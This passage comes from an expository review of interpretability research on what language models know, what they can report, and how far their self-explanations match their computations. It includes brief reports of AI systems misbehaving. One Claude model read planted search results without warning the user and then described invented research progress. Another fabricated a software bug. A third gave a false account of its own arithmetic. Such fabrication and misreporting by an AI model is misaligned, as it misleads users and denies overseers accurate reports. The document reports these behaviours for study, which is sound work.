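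Collins and Thorne attribute the models' failure to the lack of any written discussion of the new puzzle, and expected models to solve it within a year or two, once people had discussed it. Colin Fraser had found in 2023 that ChatGPT recommended switching even when the doors were made of glass. Later versions of ChatGPT got this right, which Collins and Thorne explain by discussion of Fraser's example or corrections by developers. But Collins also tried a variant with opaque doors in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Collins and Thorne write that "how it did this remains a puzzle". Their explanation does not easily account for this result, since it is unlikely that anyone had written about that variant before.

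Collins and Thorne go further and conclude that models fail as soon as people ask new kinds of questions that nobody has written about. That no longer holds in mathematics, where AI systems in 2026 proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades. Collins and Thorne did allow that machines could contribute to "hypernormal" sciences, where everyone agrees on the methods and the remaining work consists of set puzzles. Mathematics partly fits this description, because mathematicians agree unusually firmly on what counts as a proof. But Collins and Thorne describe hypernormal work as needing no creativity, which is hard to say of problems that no standard method had solved.

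The mathematical results are weaker evidence about whether models can judge which people and ideas deserve attention. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examined scientific writing for signs that the spread of language models had changed research, for instance by narrowing its range of topics, and found that research still followed established trends. This suggests that scientific communities still set their own direction, but it doesn't show how well a model would choose that direction if they let it.

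Collins and Thorne think the barrier may be temporary. They count emails and text messages as part of a group's conversation once its members know one another, so models lack admission to the group more than they lack the ability to hear. They can imagine placing a model among physicists to learn from their conversation, as Collins learned for 45 years. They add that Collins still lacked an apprenticeship in physics as a whole, and that a model would need exposure structured like one. It would also have to keep up with the group's standards, which change while a trained model's weights stay fixed unless someone updates them.

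The apocalypse puzzle may not be a case of missing knowledge. Collins and Thorne also describe overshadowing, in which a model answers the familiar version of a much-discussed problem and misses a change in the question. When told that someone had put a *dead* cat into a box with a nuclear isotope, GPT-4o gave a 50% chance of finding it alive. Collins and Thorne accept that overshadowing could also describe the models' answers about the goat. If so, the models may have known that survivors need milk and have no petrol, but not used that knowledge. Asking each model which prize a survivor would prefer would have helped show whether it lacked the knowledge or failed to use it.

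## Do language models know facts they fail to state?

A language model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state may never have learned that the capital is Olympia, or it may have learned this and failed to state it. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases. Unlike a cyclist's knowledge of how to balance, this fact is easy to put into words, so if the model has it, something goes wrong between storing it and producing it.

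### Ranking answers instead of asking for one

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to measure such knowledge. They take a question, collect correct and wrong answers to it, and count how often a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one:

*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer).

The scores can come from the model's outputs, such as its probability of writing a given answer, or from a probe that reads the model's activations while it processes the question and answer together. If the probe gives a higher *K* than every score based on outputs, Gekhman and colleagues say the model has hidden knowledge.

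Suppose a question has two correct answers, "NYC" and "New York City", and three wrong ones, which makes six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The output probabilities rank a wrong answer first, then the two correct ones, then the other two wrong ones. Each correct answer ranks above two of the three wrong ones, so *K* is 4/6. If the probe ranks both correct answers first, its *K* is 6/6, and a third of the knowledge the probe finds is hidden. But random scores would get three of the six pairs right on average, so a *K* of 4/6 is only a little better than guessing.

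A real example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives the scores for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct when asked | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
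| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gekhman and colleagues ran this test on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 families. They used about 1,700 questions of four kinds, chosen because the answers are hard to guess: who someone is married to, who makes a product, who wrote a book and which label represents a musician. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and had another language model grade every answer.

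The probe's *K* was higher than that of the best output-based score for every model and every type of question. On average it was 40% higher, with a gap of 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. (In the example with six pairs, it is 50% higher.)

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Luck can rarely explain this, since the lists for the marriage questions averaged more than 200 different answers. Sampling more answers therefore helps little by itself. The models got 21.2% of questions right when they answered once in the ordinary way, and 23.7% when the probe picked the best of the 1,000 samples. When the missing correct answers were added to the list, the probe chose correctly 32.0% of the time.

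### Looking further down the list of tokens

*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for unstated facts without training a probe. It uses Hits@*k*, the share of questions for which a token matching the correct answer is among the model's *k* highest-scoring tokens for the start of its answer. When a model answers "Seattle" to a question about the capital of Washington State, for example, "Olympia" may have the second-highest score.

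Tao and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B scored 17.2% at *k* = 1 and 57.9% at *k* = 5 on questions drawn from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. Their detailed results show lower scores at *k* = 5, from 48.3% for the most popular subjects to 36.9% for the least popular. At *k* = 100, the scores for these two groups are 90.5% and 87.1%.

These numbers make the model look far more knowledgeable than its answers do, but a token counts as a match if it shares just three consecutive characters with the correct answer. For example, "Ethiopia" would match "Olympia". With 100 tokens to choose from, a model that knows only that the answer is a place name has a good chance of a match. Even a correct match may be one of several guesses the model cannot choose between.

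In a stricter test, Tao and colleagues checked whether letting models answer "unsure" suppressed correct answers. They blocked "unsure" and other uninformative tokens, took the best remaining token and let the model continue. On the most popular DBpedia subjects, the share of correct answers rose from 9.8% to 13.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama 3 70B, the largest gain, but by only 0.2 points for Mistral 7B. So models sometimes write "unsure" when they could have answered correctly, but in most cases this accounts for only a few points. Blocking "unsure" also prevents models from giving that response when they lack the answer.

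### Could the probe have learned the answers itself?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it might pick up knowledge that the model lacks. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that a linear formula applied to a model's activations, fitted on a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated economic statistics better than the model's written answers did. The model may have had the figures and failed to write them, or its activations may have encoded only that a region was rural and poor, and the formula may have learned from the labels what that usually means for unemployment. A formula trained only on other statistics also beat the written answers, which makes the second explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because many economic statistics are correlated.

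In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues made sure that no fact appeared in both the training and test questions, so the probe could not have learned from its training that Volvo Buses makes the B58. They trained it mostly on questions that the model could answer, pairing the model's own correct answer with a wrong one it had also produced. With invented wrong answers, the probe might have learned only to spot text to which the model assigned low probability. Servedio et al. (2025) raise a related concern that earlier studies often relied on unrealistic synthetic statements.

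These precautions make it unlikely that the probe supplied the facts, but it could still have learned general signs of a good answer, such as specificity. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) distinguishes information that any model could get from the question, such as its subject, from information private to the model being tested. To separate the two, it proposes training a second probe on a different model's activations for the same question. If the second probe predicts the first model's errors as well as the first probe does, there is no reason to credit the first model with special knowledge of its own errors.

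Some probes may do little more than recognise hard questions. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe predicted whether answers were correct at most about 3 percentage points better than simple features of the prompt did. The paper points out that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, and a model need not represent that relation. *Inside-Out* is less open to the objection about hard questions, because it compares answers to the same question, so recognising a hard question doesn't help the probe. There is also some direct evidence that probes can read stored knowledge. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) finds that when researchers remove a fact from a model, the probe's recognition of the answer falls to the level for questions the model never knew.

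### How much was already in the outputs?

Even if the probe only reads what the model knows, the outputs might reveal the same knowledge. The definition in *Inside-Out* requires the probe to beat every possible output-based score, but Gekhman and colleagues could test only three. The best was the probability the model gave to "correct" when asked whether a proposed answer was correct. It did much better than the probability of the model writing the answer, especially for Llama. The probe's lead over the outputs would shrink further with a better output-based score and grow with a better probe.

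The choice of comparison changed one paper's conclusion. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reported that choosing answers to factual questions using a direction in the activations, found from fifty labelled examples, gave the correct answer up to 32 percentage points more often than choosing by the probability of the answer's text. A revised version, which compares the activations with stronger output-based scores, is titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) likewise found that adding activations to information from the outputs raised the chance of ranking a correct response above an incorrect one by only 0.0016 to 0.0596.

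Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show how a model can appear ignorant when its output scores contain the answer. They gave a small model (0.6 billion parameters) 1,200 logic problems and asked whether a proposed conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions were valid, but the model answered "YES" every time. An internal probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time. The gap between the model's own scores for "YES" and "NO" did so 89% of the time, since "YES" always scored higher but usually by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid.

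Villuri and colleagues therefore changed only the margin "YES" needed to win, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe ranked conclusions only 0.8 percentage points better than the output scores did.

A badly placed cutoff cannot explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves the ranking unchanged. Villuri and colleagues' more relevant result is that the probe's advantage in ranking became small in the larger model. But their results come from logic problems, which contain everything needed to solve them, whereas a model has to recall the maker of the Volvo B58 from memory. Their results are therefore a good reason to doubt large claims about hidden knowledge in general, but a weaker reason to doubt the claim in *Inside-Out*.

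### Recognising an answer and recalling it

Recognising an answer is easier than producing it, and the probe in *Inside-Out* scores candidate answers it is given. Similarly, students in the grammar experiments could recognise letter pairs that they did not mention in free report. Ranking an answer first is also weaker than believing it. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" the top score, but that score was only 0.465, so the probe would have classified the answer as wrong if it had to label each one right or wrong.

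In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separate storage from recall without probes, so they can test models whose activations are not public. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the text leading up to it. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it. Two questions followed the original order, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two reversed it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

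Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them without first writing out some thinking. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, since a model had to pass only one of two tests to count as having stored a fact but all four to count as knowing it. The preceding text may also have helped models work out some answers. Still, the pattern of failures suggests a problem with recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts on questions in the original order and 74% on reversed ones. Reversed questions were no harder when models could choose from a list of answers.

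### Getting the answer out

Models can recover many of these facts by thinking before they answer. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking let models state 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5–20% of those they had not stored. This suggests that thinking mainly helps models recall facts rather than work out or guess them, although the difference could also arise because a model that lacks a fact may lack the related facts needed to work it out.

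In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why thinking helps models answer questions that need no reasoning, using models whose thinking they could turn on or off. With thinking on, the models gave correct answers that were missing from as many as 100 samples with it off. Part of the benefit comes from having more steps in which to compute. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% with thinking off.

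The content of the thinking also matters. Models often listed facts related to the question, and giving Gemini 2.5 Flash a short list of these facts, with statements that gave away the answer removed, recovered most of the benefit with thinking turned off. But a model that invents a related fact while thinking is more likely to get the final answer wrong.

Light training can also improve recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models do not use their best reasoning for recall by default, and that rewarding correct answers in training can improve this reasoning. The models had presumably learned to reason mainly on mathematics and code, where they can work out a solution, whereas recalling a fact requires whatever text happens to bring it back.

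Much of this knowledge therefore resembles Collins's relational tacit knowledge, since better questions, time to think and a little training can bring it out. But it stays unsaid for different reasons. Visitors to the British laser laboratories did not know what to ask, whereas Gemma was asked for exactly the missing fact about the Volvo B58, and nothing suggests that it was withholding the answer. A closer human parallel, which both groups of researchers draw, is a name on the tip of the tongue, which may come back when a person thinks about related things.

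The answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples may be harder to recover. All the samples came from a single wording that asked only for the answer, so they show that repeating a question is a poor way to elicit a fact. A different question might still work, but the experiments on thinking used different models and do not show that thinking would bring out the answers the probe recognised.

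## Which of its working knowledge can a language model report?

A fact such as who makes the Volvo B58 stays in a model's weights from one conversation to the next. As it reads and writes, a model also works out things that apply only to the text in front of it, such as which language a passage is in or how long the current line has become. This working knowledge guides what the model does even if nobody asks about it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers at Anthropic tried to find out which parts of it Claude can put into words. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

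### Finding the words a model is ready to say

The researchers used a tool they call the Jacobian lens to look for patterns in Claude's activations that make it more likely to say a particular word, either next or later. The lens starts from the activation h_ℓ that Claude computes at layer ℓ for one token. Slightly increasing one number in h_ℓ would slightly change the final-layer activations for that token and for later ones. For very small changes, the effect is proportional to the change, so a grid of numbers, the Jacobian matrix, can describe it. Each entry gives how much one number in a final-layer activation changes per unit change in one number of h_ℓ.

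The researchers calculated these matrices for 1,000 texts and averaged them over the texts and over the positions in each text:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), where position t′ is the same as t or later.

Averaging over many texts separates what a pattern means from how the model uses it in one sentence. In the sentence about the legs of the animal that spins webs, a small push towards "spider" makes the answer "8" more likely. Suppose the push raises the score for "8" by 3 points in that sentence but doesn't change it in 999 other texts, so its average effect on "8" is 0.003. If the same push raises the score for "spider" by 0.5 points in 200 of the 1,000 texts, its average effect on "spider" is 0.1. The lens therefore labels the pattern "spider", even in the sentence where it leads to "8".

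To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ, which takes the place of all the remaining layers. They then rescale the result and multiply it by *W*, the matrix that normally turns the final activation into a score for every token:

scores = *W* × norm(J_ℓ × h_ℓ).

The highest-scoring tokens are the words the activation would, on average, lead Claude to say. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and so treats every layer as if it used the same directions as the last layer. It works well in late layers but often produces meaningless fragments in earlier ones.

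Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. There are more of these vectors than numbers in an activation, so some mixture of them can usually reproduce any activation. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the activations that can be produced by mixing only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of an activation is the closest such mixture. This part never accounted for more than a tenth of the variance in activations.

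### Do reports depend on the J-space?

The researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the lens just before Claude gave that answer. When they replaced the "Soccer" vector with the one for "Rugby", Claude answered "Rugby". This alone does not show that the J-space has a special role in reports, because a pattern for rugby outside the J-space might have worked just as well.

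To compare the two, the researchers needed to record each concept without using the lens. They asked Claude to talk about a concept, recorded the activation just before it replied, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a J-space part, which typically accounted for 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. They scaled both parts to the same strength and repeated the swaps. Swapping the J-space parts put the new concept among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainders and 88% for pure J-lens vectors.

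Part of this is unsurprising, since the researchers had chosen J-lens vectors by their effect on what Claude says. In a more informative check, they repeated the swaps of the remainders while holding the relevant J-space values fixed, and the 5% fell to zero. So even the remainders' small effect had come from later layers copying the concept into the J-space.

The J-space also matters when Claude reasons, although the researchers had not built the lens to find patterns used in reasoning. They gave Claude 90 questions that, like the one about the spider, depend on an unstated intermediate step. Swapping the J-space part of the intermediate concept changed the answer to match the new concept in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when they held the J-space values fixed. So when Claude reasons silently in this way, its intermediate steps are mostly in a form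 that it could report.

The 6–7% measures how much of the activation's variation the pattern accounts for, not how many facts it contains, so it doesn't mean that Claude can report only about a fifteenth of what it knows about rugby. The rest of the variation may reflect information about grammar, or the same information in another form.

### Writing Spanish while reporting French

If reports depend on the J-space and some other behaviour does not, researchers should be able to change what Claude says about a text without changing how it continues the text. They tested this with passages whose language was obvious but never named. They gave Claude several tasks that depended on the language, and swapped the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French" at the tokens of the question. The table shows the results for one Spanish passage.

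| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway (a French sentence interrupts the Spanish) | Yes | Yes |

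The results were similar across eight passages. Claude's answers about the language followed the swap almost every time, while its continuations and its detection of foreign sentences hardly changed. If asked about the language during the swap, Claude would have confidently given a wrong answer even though it could still write in the correct language.

"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, including those the swap did not affect. A word's presence in the J-space is therefore not proof that the model is using it for the task. Claude may not need the label to continue the passage, since it can pick up the language from the Spanish words themselves, which the swap did not change.

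### Bringing the character count into the J-space

In the Spanish experiment, the label was available whether or not Claude needed it, but this was not true of line length. The researchers showed Claude short passages with lines of a fixed width and asked it to continue the passage at the same width, say how long the lines were, or give the first letter of that number.

When Claude continued one such passage, it broke the line at about the right column, and the lens showed no numbers at any position in the prompt. When the researchers asked for the length, the lens showed numbers at twenty positions and Claude answered "46". When they asked for the first letter, it showed numbers at more positions, although Claude answered only "F".

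They then replaced every count in the forties with the corresponding one in the sixties. Claude's answer changed from "46" to "65", and from "F" to "S", but it broke the line in the same place as before. The pattern held across eleven passages. The unchanged line break is weak evidence by itself, because there was hardly any count in the J-space to replace. It is stronger evidence alongside the earlier edits to Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which Gurnee and colleagues moved the line break by changing the count directly. Together, the experiments suggest that a model can use a count to wrap text without having it in reportable form, and that asking about the count can make it reportable.

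In this respect, the character count is closer to relational tacit knowledge than to a cyclist's sense of balance. However, when asked for the number, Claude might count the characters separately instead of reporting the count it uses to break lines. Researchers could test this by editing the count that controls the line breaks and checking whether Claude's stated length changes too.

Questions and instructions can also put things into the J-space that do not match the text. The researchers showed Claude some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. "Python" rose sharply in the lens, but a probe that read the programming language from outside the J-space barely moved, although it did move when the code really was Python. In other tests, mentioning a concept was often enough to make it appear, and telling Claude to ignore the concept reduced this effect but did not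 eliminate it. A leading question may therefore create the content that the questioner is looking for.

### What Claude can do without the J-space

To see which abilities need the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words Claude was about to say, so that they would not just be blocking its answer. The table pairs some tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still do after the most extensive removal with tasks on which it fell well below an intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

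| Little or no loss | Large loss |
|---|---|
| Answering multiple-choice questions | Answering trivia questions without options |
| Finding an answer in a given passage | Summarising a text |
| Picking the odd one out | Completing an analogy |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable English | Writing a sonnet |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Translating |

Without the J-space, Claude also did badly at decoding a simple cipher, and its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. In ordinary text, most of its next-word predictions stayed the same. Those that changed tended to depend on something Claude had worked out from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a plant's name. It still wrote a fluent but more generic continuation.

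Without the J-space, Claude could still choose a correct answer to a trivia question from a list, but did much worse when it had to produce one. Anthropic's summary for general readers is therefore too simple when it includes recalling simple facts among the things Claude does without the J-space. The trivia results resemble the earlier finding that models could often recognise facts they failed to recall, although some trivia questions may also need an intermediate step.

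On school mathematics problems, removing the J-space did far less harm when Claude wrote down its working than when it answered directly. The researchers attribute this to the written steps doing part of the job that the J-space would otherwise do. If so, a questioner can look for the intermediate results of a hard problem in both the written working and the J-space, whereas a well-practised skill such as wrapping text may leave no intermediate results in either.

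### One fact in two formats

A fact can be present in an activation but in the wrong format for the model to report. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied how models keep track of several people or things in the same text. If a story describes Anna, a pilot, and then Ben, a baker, the activation for a word in Ben's description can carry information about both of them. They used probes to separate this information and found that the model stores it along largely independent directions, with one "slot" for whoever the text is currently about and another for whoever came just before.

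According to the summary in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the model can use only the current slot to answer an explicit question about a name or trait. A probe might therefore find Anna's job, "pilot", in the activation for a word about Ben, even though the model cannot answer from that copy. The model can presumably still say what Anna does by looking back at the words that described her while she was the current person.

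This makes it risky to call a fact reportable or unreportable without specifying which copy. If a probe finds information that the model fails to report, the model may be withholding it, or the probe may have read a copy that the model cannot use to answer.

### Ready to say, but not said

Claude also leaves out things that are in its J-space. In one test, an auditing program gave Claude Opus 4.5 made-up search results alleging that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. While Claude read them, "fake", "injection" and "fraud" were prominent in the lens, which suggests that it took the results for a prompt injection (text planted to manipulate a model). Claude did not warn the user, but ignored the results and described research progress that it had invented.

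Another experiment resembles the one with the swapped photographs. The researchers found pairs of outcomes between which Claude had a clear preference, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, then wrote the start of Claude's answer so that it chose the option it liked less. Claude argued for that option in 88% of cases and almost never took the choice back. Yet right after the forced choice, the word "BUT" was strongly active in its J-space, much more than when the forced choice matched its preference. When the researchers forced a factual error instead, Claude nearly always corrected it or stopped.

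Most people who defended a face they had not chosen gave no sign of noticing the swap. Claude showed a sign only in its activations. The researchers interpret "BUT" as an objection that Claude did not voice. This is plausible, though we can't tell from a single word what the objection was, and Claude might have stated it if asked a follow-up question.

### What the lens misses

The Jacobian lens can name a concept only if the vocabulary has a single token for it. "Blackmail" takes more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so it shows up as "black", and the reader has to guess the rest. The researchers tried to fix this by collecting activations from texts that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words, and the resulting tool could identify "blackmail" directly. When they used the same method to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, Claude said the composer of *Swan Lake* was German instead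 of Russian. But they had to choose the words in advance, and the tool sometimes showed Claude's final answer too early instead of the steps leading to it.

Swapping one country for another in the J-space changed Claude's answers about capitals, languages and the like in 42 of 48 trials, but swapping small number words at the same strength never worked in 48 trials. Claude may do arithmetic with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that the lens does not match.

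The lens also lists words without indicating how they fit together. "Fake" was prominent both when Claude suspected that an email scenario was staged and when Claude Opus 4.6 invented a software bug and prepared to present it as real. A reader needs the surrounding text to tell whether the word concerned someone else's deception or Claude's own.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens shows almost nothing readable. Claude may not have formed any reportable concepts by then, or they may be there in a form that the lens cannot read. An experiment that did not use the lens suggests that something changes at that depth. The researchers blended the input for two countries, such as France and China, in varying proportions. Early activations followed the proportions smoothly, but from about a third of the way through the model they settled on one country or the other. The early layers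 could still contain something reportable that the lens misses.

The most serious gap is that nobody can say in advance which tasks need the J-space. The researchers call tasks that don't need it "automatic", but they suggest defining the word as not needing the J-space, so the label can't be used to predict whether a new task will need it. They also don't know what causes information to enter the J-space when a question calls for it. Someone who wants to know whether a model can report a particular piece of working knowledge therefore still has to test that case.

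### Would predicting text produce such a space anyway?

One objection to attaching much significance to the J-space is that any capable model trained to predict text would develop something like it. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, gives a good reason to think so in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited from outside experts. A model that computes (3 + 4) × 2 without writing out the steps has to store the 7 between layers. A model that processes "Michael Jordan" retrieves basketball, Chicago and much else before it is determined which of these later steps will need. Storing "basketball" in the same way each time is efficient if many later processes may use it, but there is no such advantage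 for information that only one process ever uses.

Nanda's argument also suggests why this shared store should be related to words. A model often uses a concept to produce the word for it, so the direction for the concept tends to line up with the direction for the word. The Anthropic study found a J-space in a version of Claude that had not yet been trained as an assistant, which supports the view that training to predict text is enough to produce one.

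The objection makes the J-space less surprising, but if anything it helps explain the results of the experiments on reports. Many tasks may need the name of a language, so a shared format is useful for it. The character count is mostly used to break lines, so it can stay in its own format until someone asks for it. This explanation came after the fact, and it would be more convincing if it predicted the result for an untested skill.

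Later training changes what enters the space. In one example, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says that the pain has gone. At the same point in this message, the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous" for the finished assistant, but "pain" and "feels" for the version trained only to predict text.

The researchers also deliberately changed the J-space. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 mid-task and trained it to write down the ethical principles that applied. They then showed it transcripts in which an AI agent had faked a software bug and, without interrupting it, asked for a progress summary. The training lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 J-lens vectors for words such as "honestly" and "ethical" raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but made no difference to the original model.

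This is good evidence that what a model is ready to say overlaps with what it reasons with. It also complicates training models to report on themselves better, because the training may change the thinking the reports are supposed to describe.

### How far do outside experts agree?

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory that inspired the study. It holds that people can report information once it enters a shared workspace in the brain, from which many specialised processes can read it. Dehaene and Naccache see close parallels in Claude, and several differences. For example, people can hold only three or four things in mind at once, whereas Claude typically has about 25 active J-lens vectors. But many of these are near-synonyms or parts of one idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of those words were present at any time.

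Dehaene and colleagues also suggested a test that psychologists use to separate deliberate control from habit. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude sentences that implied a concept, such as a description of a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it to name either the country or a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier layers of the J-space hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. A correct report therefore does not show that the concept is available for every other use, such as holding the name back.

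The two neuroscientists also want to know whether the J-space represents a model's confidence and the limits of its knowledge. This matters because a model can report that it is guessing only if it can detect that it is.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long are more cautious about the word "workspace". Most of them work at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could have moral status. In the same set of commentaries, they accept that Claude has *some* representations that it can report and reason with. They are less sure that these form a single connected stream, and even less sure that the stream has the structure that the brain theory describes. They note that the lens selects directions with a large influence on the output, so it might collect patterns with little else in common. Some might be useful for arithmetic and others for creative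 writing, each through its own mechanism.

The weakest of these claims is mostly enough for deciding what a model can report. The Spanish and line-length experiments do not depend on a single stream. But if the J-space is a loose collection, accurate reports about one kind of task are weak evidence that reports about another will be accurate. The researchers found a small group of components that pass J-space contents from token to token. Disabling them cut the rate at which Claude reported planted concepts from 54% to 9%. This suggests that at least some of the machinery is shared, though Butlin and colleagues find the evidence from these components inconclusive.

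Nanda considers the evidence for a shared working memory overwhelming, but he doesn't think every claim about its properties is as well supported. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he repeated part of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights, using only 25 texts to compute the lens. Swapping concepts changed the model's reports in the expected direction, but weakly. The experiments with several languages and with misspelled words worked, but those on arithmetic and planning rhymes failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the setup or because Qwen is a weaker model.

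The results for questions with an unstated intermediate step were ambiguous. Swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the apparent effect of the intermediate concept could have come from its similarity to the answer. For example, "France" and "Paris" may have similar representations in the model. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, as one would expect if the model works in steps.

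Qwen has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". In the replication, these tokens appeared in the lens when the model read puns, crossword clues and lines of verse without context. When Nanda's group pushed the activations away from these tokens, Qwen more often missed the joke. In one case, it gave nutritional advice in response to a pun about boiled eggs being hard to beat. The group calls these results preliminary, but if they hold up, other models may have similar states that the lens cannot show because their vocabularies have no single token for them.

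Nanda's list of replicated experiments does not include the ones on the Spanish passages or the line lengths. The evidence that a question can enable a model to report its working knowledge therefore still comes from one company's models and a few texts.

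## How accurate are a model's explanations of its own behaviour?

A model that can name the language of a passage may still be unable to explain how it produced an answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. It correctly answered 95 and, when asked how, said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as most people learn to do at school. The researchers traced the computation and found no carrying in it.

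### Adding without carrying

Their method, set out in *Circuit Tracing*, uses a "replacement model", in which components that are easier to interpret imitate parts of the original. These components respond to recognisable features, such as a number that ends in 9, and the researchers follow which features activate which others on the way to the answer. For 36 + 59, they found two paths running side by side:

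- One path estimates the size of the answer. It treats the sum as something near 36 plus something near 60, and arrives at something near 92.
- The other path finds the last digit. It looks up the sum of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, as if in a memorised table, and arrives at a number ending in 5.

Together, the estimate and the last digit give the answer. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate off by less than 5 is enough to identify the right one. Here 95 is 3 away from the estimate, while 85 is 7 away and 105 is 13 away. The tens digit comes from the estimate, so Claude doesn't need to carry.

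Claude's explanation is right that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. The rest describes a valid method for reaching 95, but not the one Claude used. The researchers think Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, which describe how people add. They think it learned to do sums separately, through adjustments to its weights that made correct answers more likely, whatever the method. Nothing in this training made the explanation depend on the method Claude used, so it gave a plausible account, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did when they explained their choice of stockings.

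Claude also uses the last-digit path when the text doesn't mention a sum. In one text, it had to predict the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume appeared in 1960. The year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature for "6 plus 9" was active. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. A reader of the finished citation would have no reason to suspect that Claude had added anything.

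The false explanation is a single example from an older model, and a replacement model can miss part of what the original does. Claude may also have taken the question as a request for a method a person could follow. That would make its reply more helpful, but no more accurate as a report of what it did.

### Three things to ask a model about itself

People also ask models what they currently have in mind, or how they tend to behave. Researchers have to check the answers to each kind of question differently.

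| Target of the question | Example | What researchers can check the answer against |
|---|---|---|
| A current content | "What are you thinking about?" | A pattern that they put into the activations themselves |
| A standing disposition | "Do you like taking risks?" | The model's choices in many cases |
| The steps of a computation | "How did you get 95?" | A trace of the computation, tested by changing parts of it |

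The addition example concerns the steps of a computation, so it says little about how well models report contents or dispositions.

### When the model writes out its steps

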